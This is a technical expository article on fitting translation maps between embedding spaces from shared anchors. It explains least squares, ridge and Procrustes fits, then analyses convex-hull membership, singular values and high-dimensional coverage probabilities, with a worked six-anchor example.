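# Geometric tests of whether anchor data cover new states when a map is fitted between embedding spaces

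## How a map between embedding spaces is fitted from anchors

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model computes from an input such as a sentence or a photograph. The numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where similar inputs usually lie close together. Two models trained separately place the same inputs in spaces with different axes, and often a different number of axes, so software built on one model cannot use vectors from the other.

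A translation map is a function that takes a vector in one model's space (the source space) and predicts the corresponding vector in another's (the target space). Engineers fit it from anchors, which are inputs that both models have processed, so both vectors are known. A search engine can then adopt a better model for queries without recomputing its stored document vectors, or a researcher can transfer a tool built inside one language model to another. Because the map is fitted only to the anchors, it may not hold at a new state, meaning an input outside the anchor set. Geometric tests of coverage are meant to assess whether it does, using the positions of the source vectors.

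Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted a map of this kind from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemma-3-12B, two openly available language models. Their vectors were hidden states, the numbers inside the network at the last word or word fragment of a text, taken from a layer a little before the middle of each model. The anchors were 12,800 texts made from 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each used once in full and once cut to its first half. On other texts of the same kind, the map reached an R² of 0.70, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average vector. The same map had an R² of 0.47 on Yelp reviews and 0.26 on answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

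### Three ways to fit the map

Let n be the number of anchors and d the dimension of the source space. Stack the anchors' source vectors as the rows of a matrix X, with n rows and d columns, and their target vectors as the rows of Y. The first step is centring: subtract the anchors' mean source vector μX from every row of X, and their mean target vector μY from every row of Y. From here on X and Y stand for the centred matrices. The map then has the form

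M(x) = (x − μX)W + μY

and the fitting consists in choosing the matrix W. Centring absorbs any constant offset between the two spaces, which leaves W to describe how departures from the average in one space go with departures from the average in the other. Both means should come from the anchors alone. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, who mapped between 14 image models, centre their test vectors with the training means for this reason, since otherwise information about the test faces would leak into the fit.

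Ordinary least squares picks the W with the smallest total squared error at the anchors:

minimise ‖XW − Y‖², which gives W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. The inverse exists only if the anchors vary in every direction of the source space. Otherwise, infinitely many matrices fit equally well, and the usual choice is the smallest, W = X⁺Y, where X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X.

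Ridge regression adds a penalty on large entries of W:

minimise ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖², which gives W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

with I the identity matrix and λ a positive number. This inverse always exists. The price is that ridge pulls predictions towards μY, hardest along directions in which the anchors vary least. Sadeghi and Becker chose λ by the error on 3,200 held-out neutral texts. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, chose it by leaving out each anchor in turn and predicting it from the rest. Both procedures tune λ for states that resemble the anchors, and a value that suits those may be a poor one for a state that does not.

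The third fit allows only rotations and reflections. It is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and Peter Schönemann published the solution in 1966:

minimise ‖XW − Y‖² subject to WᵀW = I, which gives W = GHᵀ

where G and H come from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = GDHᵀ (the next part explains the decomposition). As written, this needs spaces of equal dimension. Rubab and colleagues, whose models output between 256 and 1,408 numbers, pad the shorter vectors with zeros.

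An orthogonal map preserves all distances and angles, so it can work only if these already match in the two spaces. *When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) shows how the error depends on the mismatch. If both sets of vectors have dimension D, and the dot product of two inputs differs between the spaces by at most δ in root mean square over all pairs, then the best orthogonal map leaves an average squared distance of at most √(2D)·δ between mapped and actual vectors. With 512 dimensions and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.32, which is loose but still informative for vectors of length one, whose squared distance can be as large as 4. The bound covers only the inputs used to fit the map, so it does not guarantee a small error on a new state.

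Which fitting method works best depends on the models and on the number of anchors per dimension. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, used about as many anchors as dimensions and passed the translated vectors to an image classifier built for the target space. On a task with 100 classes, accuracy averaged 0.71 with the orthogonal map and 0.62 with least squares, compared with 0.76 for vectors that needed no translation. With so few anchors, least squares can fit chance patterns in them, which is probably why the orthogonal map did better. Rubab and colleagues had about 3,500 anchor images for 512 dimensions in one of their face datasets, and the better method varied with the pair of models. From a model named ArcFace to one named AdaFace, the orthogonal map ranked the right person first in 98.5% of searches and least squares in 97.6%.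 From AdaFace to a model named KPRPE, the orthogonal map did so in 78.0% and least squares in 83.7%.

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) avoid fitting a matrix in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*. They replace each vector with its relative representation, the list of its cosine similarities to the anchors, computed separately in each space. Rotating, reflecting or rescaling a space leaves this list unchanged, so an input has the same list in any two spaces that differ only in those ways.

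### Span, singular values and condition number

The span of the anchors is the set of all points that can be reached by adding positive or negative multiples, of any size, of the centred anchor vectors to the anchors' mean. It is a line, a plane, or a flat subspace of higher dimension. Its dimension cannot exceed d or n − 1. The second limit holds because the centred vectors sum to zero, so the last one is determined by the others. For example, a hundred anchors in a space of 4,000 dimensions span a subspace of at most 99 dimensions.

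Membership of the span is a yes-or-no affair, and it hides a good deal. Anchors may vary hugely along one direction and by a hair along another, and both directions count as spanned. Singular values record the difference. The singular value decomposition writes the centred matrix as a sum,

X = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which v₁, v₂ and so on are perpendicular directions of length one in the source space, and u₁, u₂ and so on are perpendicular lists of length one with an entry for each anchor. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are never negative. The square of σᵢ equals the sum of the anchors' squared coordinates along vᵢ, so a large singular value marks a direction in which the anchors spread widely, and a singular value of zero marks a direction outside the span.

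Singular values matter for the fit because least squares divides by them. In terms of the decomposition,

W = (1/σ₁)v₁u₁ᵀY + (1/σ₂)v₂u₂ᵀY + …

with one term for each singular value above zero. If the anchors hardly vary along vᵢ, then 1/σᵢ is large, and a slight error in the target vectors becomes a large error in the slope of the map along vᵢ. The condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, measures how uneven this is. At a condition number of 20, the same error in Y can do twenty times as much damage to the slope in the worst direction as in the best.

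Real anchors can easily have this problem, because embeddings tend to crowd into a small part of the space. In *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024) turn a list of similarities back into a target vector by inverting the matrix of target anchors. The inverse is unstable when anchors point in nearly the same direction. Dropping near-duplicate anchors lowered the matrix's condition number and brought the reconstructed vectors closer to the true ones.

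### Three sources of error at a new state

Measure x from the anchor mean μX, and suppose that the true relation between the spaces is

y = a + xA + g(x) + e

The first two terms are a straight-line relation with offset a and slope matrix A. The term g(x) is the relation's curvature. The last term, e, is noise, the part of the target vector that the source vector does not determine. For language models, this noise usually arises because the target vector contains information about the text that the source vector lacks. It is rarely measurement error, since the same text gives almost the same vector each time.

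A least-squares prediction is always a weighted sum of the anchors' target vectors (before centring), k₁y₁ + … + kₙyₙ. The weights add up to one, and they depend on the source vectors alone: kᵢ is 1/n plus the i-th entry of xX⁺. Putting the true relation into this sum splits the gap between the prediction and a + xA + g(x) into three parts:

error = Σkᵢeᵢ − x(I − X⁺X)A + [Σkᵢg(xᵢ) − g(x)]

The first part is anchor noise, which largely cancels when the weights are small and spread over many anchors, but grows when the prediction uses large weights of opposite sign. The new state's own noise adds to this, and no choice of anchors removes it.

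The second part comes from directions that the anchors leave undetermined. The matrix X⁺X projects onto the span of the anchors, so x(I − X⁺X) is the portion of the new state that lies outside that span. The fitted map sends that portion to zero, whatever the true slope is there. Adding more anchors of the same kind reduces the noise but not this part, which shrinks only when new anchors vary in the missing direction.

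The third part is curvature. The fitted map is linear but the true relation is not, and the nonlinear part of the true relation at the new state differs from the value implied by the weighted anchors.

Armstrong and colleagues prove a version of this split for ridge maps. They consider the difference δ between the mean source vectors of two groups of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests. They assume a linear relation with noise that averages to zero and is independent of the source vector. The noise then drops out on average, leaving an error of −λδ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹A, which is small when the anchors vary strongly along δ. The formula has no term for curvature because they assume the relation is linear. They tested this assumption separately by fitting a kernel map, which can curve. Over 110 ordered pairs of language models, it raised R² by only about 0.05 at middle depth. This is decent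 evidence that the relation is close to linear where there are anchors, but little evidence about regions without them.

A drop in R², like the one from 0.70 to 0.26 in the Llama-to-Gemma map, does not show which of the three causes produced it. Computing R² also requires the target vectors of the new states, and once those are known, the map is not needed for those states. A coverage criterion is computed from the source vectors of the anchors and the new states, and is meant to warn of error before any target vector of a new state is known. Convex-hull membership tests whether the new state is a weighted average of the anchors. The covering radius is the largest distance from any state in a stated collection to its nearest anchor. Effective rank counts the directions in which the anchors vary appreciably, and spectral coverage measures how strongly they vary along the directions in which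 the new state lies.

The weights kᵢ and the portion of x outside the span depend only on source vectors, so a criterion computed from those vectors can in principle track the first two parts of the error, up to the unknown sizes of the noise and of A. It can account for curvature only by assuming a limit on how sharply the relation bends, because the function g cannot be inferred from the source vectors. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, a doctoral thesis on maps between embedding spaces, similarly concedes that whether two given models share enough geometry for a useful map can still only be found out by trying.

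### A six-anchor example

An example small enough to check by hand separates the three errors. Six anchors lie in a source space of three dimensions, at

(2, 0, 0), (−2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0), (0, −2, 0), (0, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0, −0.1).

The anchors' mean is the origin, so they are centred. The sum of squares is 8 along the first axis, 8 along the second and 0.02 along the third, so the singular values are 2.83, 2.83 and 0.14, and the condition number is 20. The anchors span the whole space, but they vary very little along the third axis.

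The true relation is linear in every target coordinate except one, which equals x₁x₂. At each of the six anchors, x₁ or x₂ is zero, so the product is also zero. Least squares and ridge therefore both predict zero for this coordinate everywhere. That prediction is wrong wherever x₁ and x₂ are both nonzero, but the error can't be detected from the anchors' target vectors.

The new states are P (0.5, 0.5, 0), Q (3, 0, 0), R (0, 0, 1) and S (0.9, 0.9, 0). With noiseless anchors, the least-squares map is exact at Q and R, although Q lies 1.5 times as far out as the anchors on its axis and R lies ten times as far out as those on its axis. At P and S, the map predicts the linear coordinates correctly but predicts zero for the curved coordinate, whose true value is 0.25 at P and 0.81 at S.

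The prediction at R is sensitive to noise in the anchors. If one target coordinate of the anchor at (0, 0, 0.1) is off by 0.01, the prediction at R moves by about 0.05, five times the original error, because the map extends a slope fitted to two anchors only 0.2 apart. The same error at the anchor (2, 0, 0) moves the prediction at Q by about 0.009. If the two anchors on the third axis were at the origin instead, the anchors would no longer span the third direction, and minimum-norm least squares would predict their mean target vector at R, however steep the true relation along that axis.

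## Convex-hull membership: the definition, the test and what it guarantees

The convex hull of the anchors is the set of all weighted averages of their source vectors. Write x₁, …, xₙ for those vectors. A new state x lies in the hull if there are weights w₁, …, wₙ such that

x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1

The hull of two anchors is a line segment, and the hull of three is usually a triangle. The hull contains only the points that lie between the anchors, whereas their span extends without limit.

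A state can fall within the anchors' range on every coordinate and still be outside their convex hull. In an example from the statistical software company SAS, 14 observations of two variables form a rough triangle. One variable runs from 10 to 30 and the other from 62 to 95. The corner near (10, 62) is within both ranges but outside the hull, and no observation is close to it.

A prediction inside the hull is commonly called interpolation, and one outside it extrapolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, adopt this as their formal definition and count the boundary as inside. They mention an older usage from time series analysis, in which interpolation meant filling in values between observations and extrapolation meant forecasting. The hull extends the idea of lying between observations to many dimensions.

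"Interpolation" also has another meaning in machine learning. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) uses it to mean fitting the training data exactly, noise included. This describes the fitted function, whereas hull membership describes where a state lies. A least-squares map fitted to 300 anchors in 4,096 dimensions will normally reproduce all 300 target vectors exactly, wherever the new states lie. Maiorca found that the accuracy of a least-squares map dropped sharply at around 700 to 800 anchors and then recovered. Several of the models in that thesis, including BERT, output 768-dimensional vectors, so the drop probably marks the point at which an exact fit stops being possible, which has no connection with the hull.

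A third usage is *interpolation on the manifold*, where the manifold is the curved surface near which real data tend to lie. A state can be between anchors along that surface but outside their hull. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) suggests that most predictions of deep networks are interpolations of this kind.

### Testing membership without building the hull

In *Polyhedral computation FAQ*, Fukuda advises against testing membership by computing the flat faces that bound the hull and checking each new state against an inequality for every face. His reason is that the number of faces often grows exponentially with the dimension. For a large number of random points on a sphere, the hull has about 6.8 faces per point in 4 dimensions and about 200 billion per point in 15.

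The practical test looks for the weights w₁, …, wₙ directly. They must be non-negative and satisfy d + 1 linear equations, one for each coordinate and one requiring them to sum to 1. Deciding whether such weights exist is a linear programme, for which efficient solvers are widely available. For Sadeghi and Becker's map from Llama to Gemma, with 12,800 anchors in 4,096 dimensions, the programme would have 12,800 unknowns and 4,097 equations.

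If no such weights exist, then some flat boundary separates the state from all the anchors. In symbols, there is a direction z and a threshold t with z·xᵢ ≤ t for every anchor and z·x > t. Fukuda finds it with a second linear programme:

maximise z·x − t, subject to z·xᵢ ≤ t for every i, and z·x − t ≤ 1

The last condition only keeps the maximum finite. The state is outside the hull exactly when the maximum is above zero, and the direction z and threshold t then give a proof that anyone can check. In the six-anchor example, the direction (1, 0, 0) and the threshold 2 prove that Q, at (3, 0, 0), is outside, since no anchor has a first coordinate above 2. Likewise, the direction (0, 0, 1) and the threshold 0.1 prove that R, at (0, 0, 1), is outside.

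A yes-or-no answer gives no idea of how far outside a state is. For that, Filippozzi, Gonçalves and Santos (2021), in *First-order methods for the convex hull membership problem*, set up a quadratic programme:

minimise ‖w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − x‖², subject to wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1

The square root of the minimum is the distance from x to the hull, which is zero if x is inside. One method, Kalantari's Triangle Algorithm, keeps a trial point p in the hull and looks for an anchor at least as close to x as to p. If there is one, the algorithm moves p to the point nearest x on the line segment from p to that anchor, then searches again. If there is none, x is outside the hull, and its distance from the hull is at least half its distance from p and at most that full distance.

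When x is inside the hull, p may approach x without reaching it, so the algorithm needs a tolerance. In practice, "inside" means "within a small distance of the hull". With a tolerance of 1% of the distance from x to its farthest anchor, the search can take up to 480,000 steps.

In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) computed such distances for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The farthest test image was about 3,500 units of pixel distance from the hull of the training images. This is a substantial gap, given that two training images were 4,838 units apart on average. *Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on the health effects of chemical mixtures, describes a relative measure for hypothetical changes in exposure, which divides the distance from the changed point to the hull by the size of the change.

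### Affine maps preserve membership

Least squares, ridge and Procrustes all give a map of the form M(x) = xW + c, where the constant c equals μY − μXW. A map of this form is called affine. If x is an average of the anchors with weights wᵢ, then

M(x) = (Σwᵢxᵢ)W + c = Σwᵢ(xᵢW + c) = ΣwᵢM(xᵢ)

The constant can move inside the sum because the weights add up to one, so the prediction M(x) is the average of the mapped anchors with the same weights. A state inside the anchors' hull therefore maps to a point inside the hull of the mapped anchors. The mapped anchors are themselves predictions, so if the fit is imperfect, M(x) can still lie outside the hull of the anchors' true target vectors.

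The converse fails when W flattens a direction, because a state outside the hull can then have a prediction inside the mapped hull. In the variant of the six-anchor example with two anchors moved to the origin, R is outside the hull, but its prediction is the mean of the anchors' target vectors, which is well inside the mapped hull. A membership test on predicted target vectors would not detect that R is outside the hull, so the test should be run in the source space.

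The same algebra shows that stretching or shrinking the source axes leaves membership unchanged. Scaling every vector to length one, a common step before fitting, is not affine and changes it. All the vectors then lie on a sphere, and no point on a sphere is a weighted average of other points on it. Armstrong and colleagues scale their source vectors this way, so every new state in their experiments is outside the hull unless it coincides with an anchor, and the test can't be used there to separate good states from bad ones.

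### What membership guarantees when the relation is curved

Let f(x) be one coordinate of the true relation without its noise, and suppose that the second derivative of f along any straight line is never larger than b in size. The number b limits how sharply the relation can bend. Let x be in the hull, with weights wᵢ. Expanding f around x gives, for each anchor,

f(xᵢ) = f(x) + (slope of f at x)·(xᵢ − x) + rᵢ, where |rᵢ| ≤ (b/2)‖xᵢ − x‖²

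Now multiply each line by wᵢ and add them up. The slope terms cancel, because Σwᵢ(xᵢ − x) = x − x = 0. What remains is

|Σwᵢf(xᵢ) − f(x)| ≤ (b/2) Σwᵢ‖xᵢ − x‖²

Averaging the anchors' true targets gives an error of at most b/2 times the weighted mean squared distance from the state to the anchors. No smaller bound holds in general. *Some Sharp Error Bounds for Multivariate Linear Interpolation and Extrapolation* (Cao, Wen and Yuan, 2022) shows that the function (b/2)‖x‖² reaches this bound exactly.

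The bound concerns an average of true targets, but it carries over to the fitted map. Since M(x) = ΣwᵢM(xᵢ), the map's error in the same coordinate is

M(x) − f(x) = Σwᵢ[M(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)] + [Σwᵢf(xᵢ) − f(x)]

The first sum is a weighted average of the map's errors at the anchors, so it cannot exceed the largest of those errors. The second bracket is the curvature error, which the bound limits.

Membership therefore limits two of the three sources of error at a new state fairly well. The hull lies within the span, so a least-squares map has no undetermined directions at x. Membership also limits the effect of anchor noise. Among all weights that sum to one and reproduce x, the least-squares weights kᵢ have the smallest sum of squares. The hull weights are one such set, and their squares sum to at most 1, so the kᵢ² do too. If the noise is independent and equally strong at every anchor, its variance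 in the prediction is then no larger than at a single anchor. The sum of the kᵢ² is the state's leverage, which some statisticians use instead of the hull to mark where extrapolation begins. Membership limits the third source of error, curvature, only through the distances from x to the anchors with positive hull weights.

Usually many sets of weights produce the same state, and some give a much better bound than others. *Locality Regularized Reconstruction* (Mueller, Murphy and Tasissa, 2024) studies the linear programme that minimises Σwᵢ‖xᵢ − x‖², which is the sum in the bound. Unless the anchors are specially aligned, at most d + 1 of the weights in its solution are positive. The anchors with positive weights are corners of one cell in the Delaunay triangulation, which divides the hull into triangles (or their higher-dimensional counterparts) so that the sphere through each cell's corners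 has no other anchor inside it. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) analyses averages over such cells as a prediction method. Finding the cell that contains x is manageable, but the computation needed for the whole triangulation grows exponentially with the dimension.

In the six-anchor example, the curved target coordinate is x₁x₂, for which b = 1. The state S = (0.9, 0.9, 0) is inside the hull, with weights 0.45 on (2, 0, 0), 0.45 on (0, 2, 0) and 0.05 on each of the two anchors on the third axis. Its squared distance is 2.02 to each of the first two anchors and 1.63 to each of the other two, so the bound is ½(0.9 × 2.02 + 0.1 × 1.63), or about 0.99. The least-squares map fits all six anchors exactly, but its error at S is 0.81, about 80% of the bound.

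P, at (0.5, 0.5, 0), is also inside the hull. Its best weights are 0.25 on each of the same four anchors, which gives a bound of 0.75. Weights of 0.5 on (2, 0, 0), 0.25 on (−2, 0, 0) and 0.25 on (0, 2, 0) also produce P, but the bound rises to 1.75 because (−2, 0, 0) is far from P.

Outside the hull, some weights must be negative. The derivation still works if |wᵢ| replaces wᵢ in the bound, so the guarantee weakens gradually as a state leaves the hull. For a state on the line through two anchors and beyond both, Cao and colleagues cite a sharper classical bound on the error, b/2 times the product of the distances to the two anchors. Q is 1 and 5 away from the anchors on its axis, and R is 0.9 and 1.1 away from those on its axis.

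| State | Position | Bound on curvature error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (0.5, 0.5, 0) | inside | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| S (0.9, 0.9, 0) | inside | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Q (3, 0, 0) | outside | 2.50 | 0 |
| R (0, 0, 1) | outside | 0.50 | 0 |

The errors at Q and R are zero because this relation happens to be straight along the axes. But the bounds alone contradict the simple rule, since R is outside the hull and has the smallest bound of the four. However, R is not protected against noise. Its weights on the two nearby anchors are 5.5 and −4.5, so errors of 0.01 at those anchors could add up to 0.1 at R. Inside the hull, errors of 0.01 at the anchors can contribute at most 0.01.

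Membership therefore helps against curvature only when nearby anchors carry most of the weight. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, similarly argue that a state just outside the hull but close to known points may be easier to predict than one inside it where points are sparse. They still expect states outside to be harder in most practical cases. The hull of high-dimensional data can have a sparse interior. For one of Yousefzadeh's test photographs, the nearest point of the hull was a weighted average of 26 training images, none weighted above 0.12. The nearest single training image can be much farther from a test photograph than the hull is, so a short distance to the hull does not imply that any anchor is near.

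### Fewer anchors than dimensions

The hull of n anchors lies within their span, so it too has at most n − 1 dimensions. Enclosing any volume in d-dimensional space takes at least d + 1 anchors. With fewer, the hull is flat, like a triangle in a room, and a point just above the triangle's centre is outside it. Any state with a component outside the anchors' span is outside their hull, however close it lies.

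Balestriero and colleagues point out that the chance of a new point falling in the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing all the data, which may be well below the embedding dimension d. If there are more anchors than that dimension, a new point can fall in the hull, though this isn't necessarily likely. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that computing the hull is useless when there are more dimensions than points, since a new point will almost never fall in it, but this assumes that new points can vary in every direction.

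Work on language models often uses fewer anchors than the space has dimensions. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) compare models through 300 anchor prompts in spaces of 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions. The convex hull of those anchors has at most 299 dimensions, less than a tenth as many as any of these spaces.

In such cases it helps to split the distance to the hull into two parts. By Pythagoras, its square is the squared distance from the state to the anchors' span plus the squared distance, within the span, from the state's projection to the hull. The membership test returns "outside" for any nonzero component outside the span, but the least-squares error from that component shrinks as the component does.

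A small component may do little harm. Armstrong and colleagues fitted some of their ridge maps to only 256 reviews. The hull of 256 points has at most 255 dimensions, while the source spaces had more than 1,500. They used the maps to transfer a sentiment probe, a direction that separates positive from negative reviews, from one model to another. The transferred probe classified 88.8% of reviews correctly, 1.4 percentage points less than the target model's own probe.

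## How often new points fall inside the hull as dimension grows

With more anchors than dimensions, a new state can fall inside the hull. How often it does depends on the number of anchors, the dimension and the distribution of the states. If the anchors are independent draws from one distribution, the chance that their hull contains a given point x depends mainly on the half-space depth of x.

### Half-space depth

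A plane through x, meaning a flat subspace of d − 1 dimensions, cuts the source space into two half-spaces. Each half-space has some probability of containing a randomly drawn anchor. The half-space depth of x, written h, is the smallest of these probabilities over all planes through x. John Tukey proposed it in 1975 as a measure of how central a point is. h is about ½ at the centre of a symmetric cloud of points and falls to zero towards the edge.

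If a half-space with x on its boundary contains no anchor, that boundary separates x from all the anchors, so x is outside the hull. For x to be inside, every half-space through x must therefore contain at least one anchor, including the half-space with the smallest probability, h. The chance that at least one of n anchors falls there is at most n times h, so

P(x is in the hull) ≤ n·h

For a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction, h is Φ(−r), where r is the distance of x from the centre and Φ(−r) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −r. This is because the half-space with the smallest probability lies beyond the plane through x at right angles to the line from the centre to x. The squared distance of a random point from the centre is a sum of d squares that each average 1, so a typical new state lies at a distance of about √d. Its depth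 is then about Φ(−√d), which shrinks roughly like e^(−d/2).

With 50,000 anchors, n·h is about 39 at d = 10, which sets no useful limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. It falls to about 0.19 at d = 20 and about 0.001 at d = 30. At BERT's 768 dimensions, n·h would reach 1 only with more than 10¹⁶⁸ anchors.

These figures are for a state at a distance of exactly √d from the centre. Random states vary in distance, and closer ones are much more likely to be inside the hull. Capping the bound at 1 for each random new state and then averaging gives 0.95 at d = 10, 0.46 at d = 20 and 0.06 at d = 30. So at 30 dimensions a few per cent of new states might still be inside, nearly all of them unusually close to the centre.

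The calculation also holds for Gaussian anchors that spread much more widely in some directions than in others, because stretching the axes does not change which points are inside the hull. Distances must then be measured in standard deviations along each direction. The hull test depends on how many directions the anchors vary in but not on how much they vary in each, so a direction with a thousandth of the spread of the others lowers the chance of being inside as much as they do.

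### How many anchors are enough

If n·h is small, x is probably outside the hull, but a large n·h is not enough to prove that x is inside. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) shows that, for any distribution, the hull contains x with probability above 1 − 2^(−d) if n is at least 3d/h.

Their proof supposes that x is outside the hull and takes the plane through the hull point nearest to x, perpendicular to the line from x to that point. Barring coincidences, at most d anchors lie on this plane. All the others lie on the far side from x, and each has a chance of at most 1 − h of falling there. An extra anchor therefore tends to multiply the chance of x being outside by 1 − h. Allowing for the number of ways to choose the anchors on the plane, the factor for the n-th anchor is at most n(1 − h)/(n − d). This is below 1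 once n exceeds d/h, and from then on the chance of being outside falls quickly.

Together, the two results give a range for the number of anchors at which x has an even chance of being inside. It is at least 1/(2h) and at most 3d/h, rounded up. For Gaussian anchors and a new state at distance √d, the numbers are:

| Dimension | Depth h | n·h with 50,000 anchors | Anchors for an even chance: at least | at most |
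|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 39 | 640 | 38,000 |
| 20 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.19 | 129,000 | 15.5 million |
| 30 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | 23 million | 4.2 billion |
| 768 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶⁹ | 10⁻¹⁶⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁶⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁷¹ |

At d = 10, then, 50,000 anchors are more than enough, and a state at the typical distance is inside the hull with probability above 0.999. The range is wide, but depth alone cannot narrow it much, because the product of depth and the number of anchors needed varies between distributions. This product equals d at the centre of a Gaussian, but Hayakawa and colleagues construct other distributions for which it is about 2 or less in any dimension.

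The centre is easy to cover. James Wendel showed in 1963 that, for a symmetric distribution, the chance that the centre is outside the hull of n points in d dimensions equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This is ½ when n = 2d, so 1,536 anchors give an even chance of covering the centre at d = 768. Uli Wagner and Emo Welzl proved in 2001 that, for any continuous distribution, no point has a higher chance of being inside than Wendel's formula gives. With fewer than 2d anchors, any given state is therefore more likely to be outside than inside.

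The average of many states is more likely to fall inside the hull than a single state is. The mean of 100 independent new states lies about a tenth as far from the centre as a single state does. At d = 768 its depth is about 0.003, and with 825,000 Gaussian anchors it is almost certainly inside the hull. When a researcher applies a translation map to the average of a group of prompts, that average could therefore be inside the hull even though every prompt in the group is outside.

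### The exact formula for Gaussian points

There is also an exact answer for Gaussian anchors. *Absorption probabilities for Gaussian polytopes and regular spherical simplices* (Kabluchko and Zaporozhets, 2017) derives it by turning the question into one about cones. The new state x is in the hull if some non-negative weights, not all zero, make the weighted sum of the differences xᵢ − x equal to zero. This gives d equations in n unknown weights, and the solutions form a random subspace of n − d dimensions. After a change of coordinates, the question is whether a completely random subspace of that dimension meets a fixed cone with n edges, one for each anchor.

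The answer depends on the faces of the cone. Pick a random point in the n-dimensional space and find the nearest point of the cone. Let bₖ be the probability that this nearest point lies in the interior of a face with k dimensions. Then

P(x is outside the hull) = 2(b_(d−1) + b_(d−3) + b_(d−5) + …)

The chance that a new point falls outside the hull is twice the sum of every second face probability bₖ, starting from dimension d − 1 and going down. Each bₖ is the number of ways to choose k of the n anchors, multiplied by two solid angles. One is the share of directions that the face takes up within its own subspace, and the other is the share that point straight out from it.

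The formula is easy to check in two special cases. In one dimension it reduces to 2/(n + 1), the chance that the new point is the largest or smallest of n + 1 draws. When x is fixed at the centre, the face probabilities become those of n coin tosses, and the result is Wendel's formula.

### Cubes, balls and other shapes

The number of anchors needed, n, depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) reviews the known cases. For points spread evenly through a cube, the hull goes from filling almost none of the cube to filling almost all of it when n passes about 2.139^d, which is about 10³³ points at d = 100. For points spread evenly through a ball, the threshold grows faster than any exponential in d. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi,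 2019) shows that if n grows like (d/(2x))^(d/2) for fixed x, the share of the ball inside the hull tends to e^(−x). At d = 100, a new point therefore has an even chance of falling inside the hull when n is about 10⁹³.

The ball is so hard to cover because a typical point in it has very little depth. In a ball of radius 1, nearly all the volume is near the surface, so a typical point lies within about 1/d of it. The slice of the ball beyond such a point, which determines the point's depth, contains only about (2/d)^(d/2) of the volume, up to smaller factors.

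Chakraborti and colleagues prove that for every symmetric log-concave distribution on a convex body, including the uniform distribution on any symmetric convex shape, the number of points must be at least exponential in d before new points often fall inside the hull. Their proof splits the shape into deep and shallow points. Few points are deep, and the shallow ones are rarely inside the hull because of the bound n·h. For the same family, the later paper *Sharp estimates for the Cramér transform of log-concave measures and geometric applications* (2024) shows that, under suitable conditions, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull jumps from near 0 to near 1 around a single sample size that is exponential in d. For a Gaussian, this size is roughly e^(d/2).

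### A theorem about a different event

In 1988, Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi published a theorem about n points drawn evenly from a d-dimensional ball. It concerns the chance that every point is a corner of the hull, so that none lies in the hull of the others. For any fixed ε above zero, as d grows, that chance tends to 1 when n = 2^(d/2)·d^(−ε) and to 0 when n = 2^(d/2)·d^(3/4+ε). Balestriero and colleagues open their argument with this theorem but state it as a result about a single new point, whose chance of falling in the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it.

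A short proof in *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (2018) shows where the 2^(d/2) comes from. If y is in the hull of points x₁, …, xₙ from a ball of radius 1, then y·xᵢ ≥ ‖y‖² for at least one xᵢ, because the weighted average of the products y·xᵢ is ‖y‖². This places y in the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre to xᵢ. Each smaller ball has at most 2^(−d) of the full volume, so the n smaller balls, and the hull inside them, cover at most n/2^d of it. If the points are drawn uniformly, the chance that any of the n points lies in the hull of the others is therefore at most about n²/2^d, which is small when n is well below 2^(d/2).

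Around n = 2^(d/2), a few sampled points begin to fall inside the hull and stop being corners, but nearly all the rest are still corners. A new point is then almost certainly outside the hull. At d = 100, the threshold in the misquoted theorem is about 10¹³ points, but the chance that a new point is inside their hull is below 10⁻¹⁷. The true threshold, from Bonnet and colleagues' formula, is 10⁹³ points.

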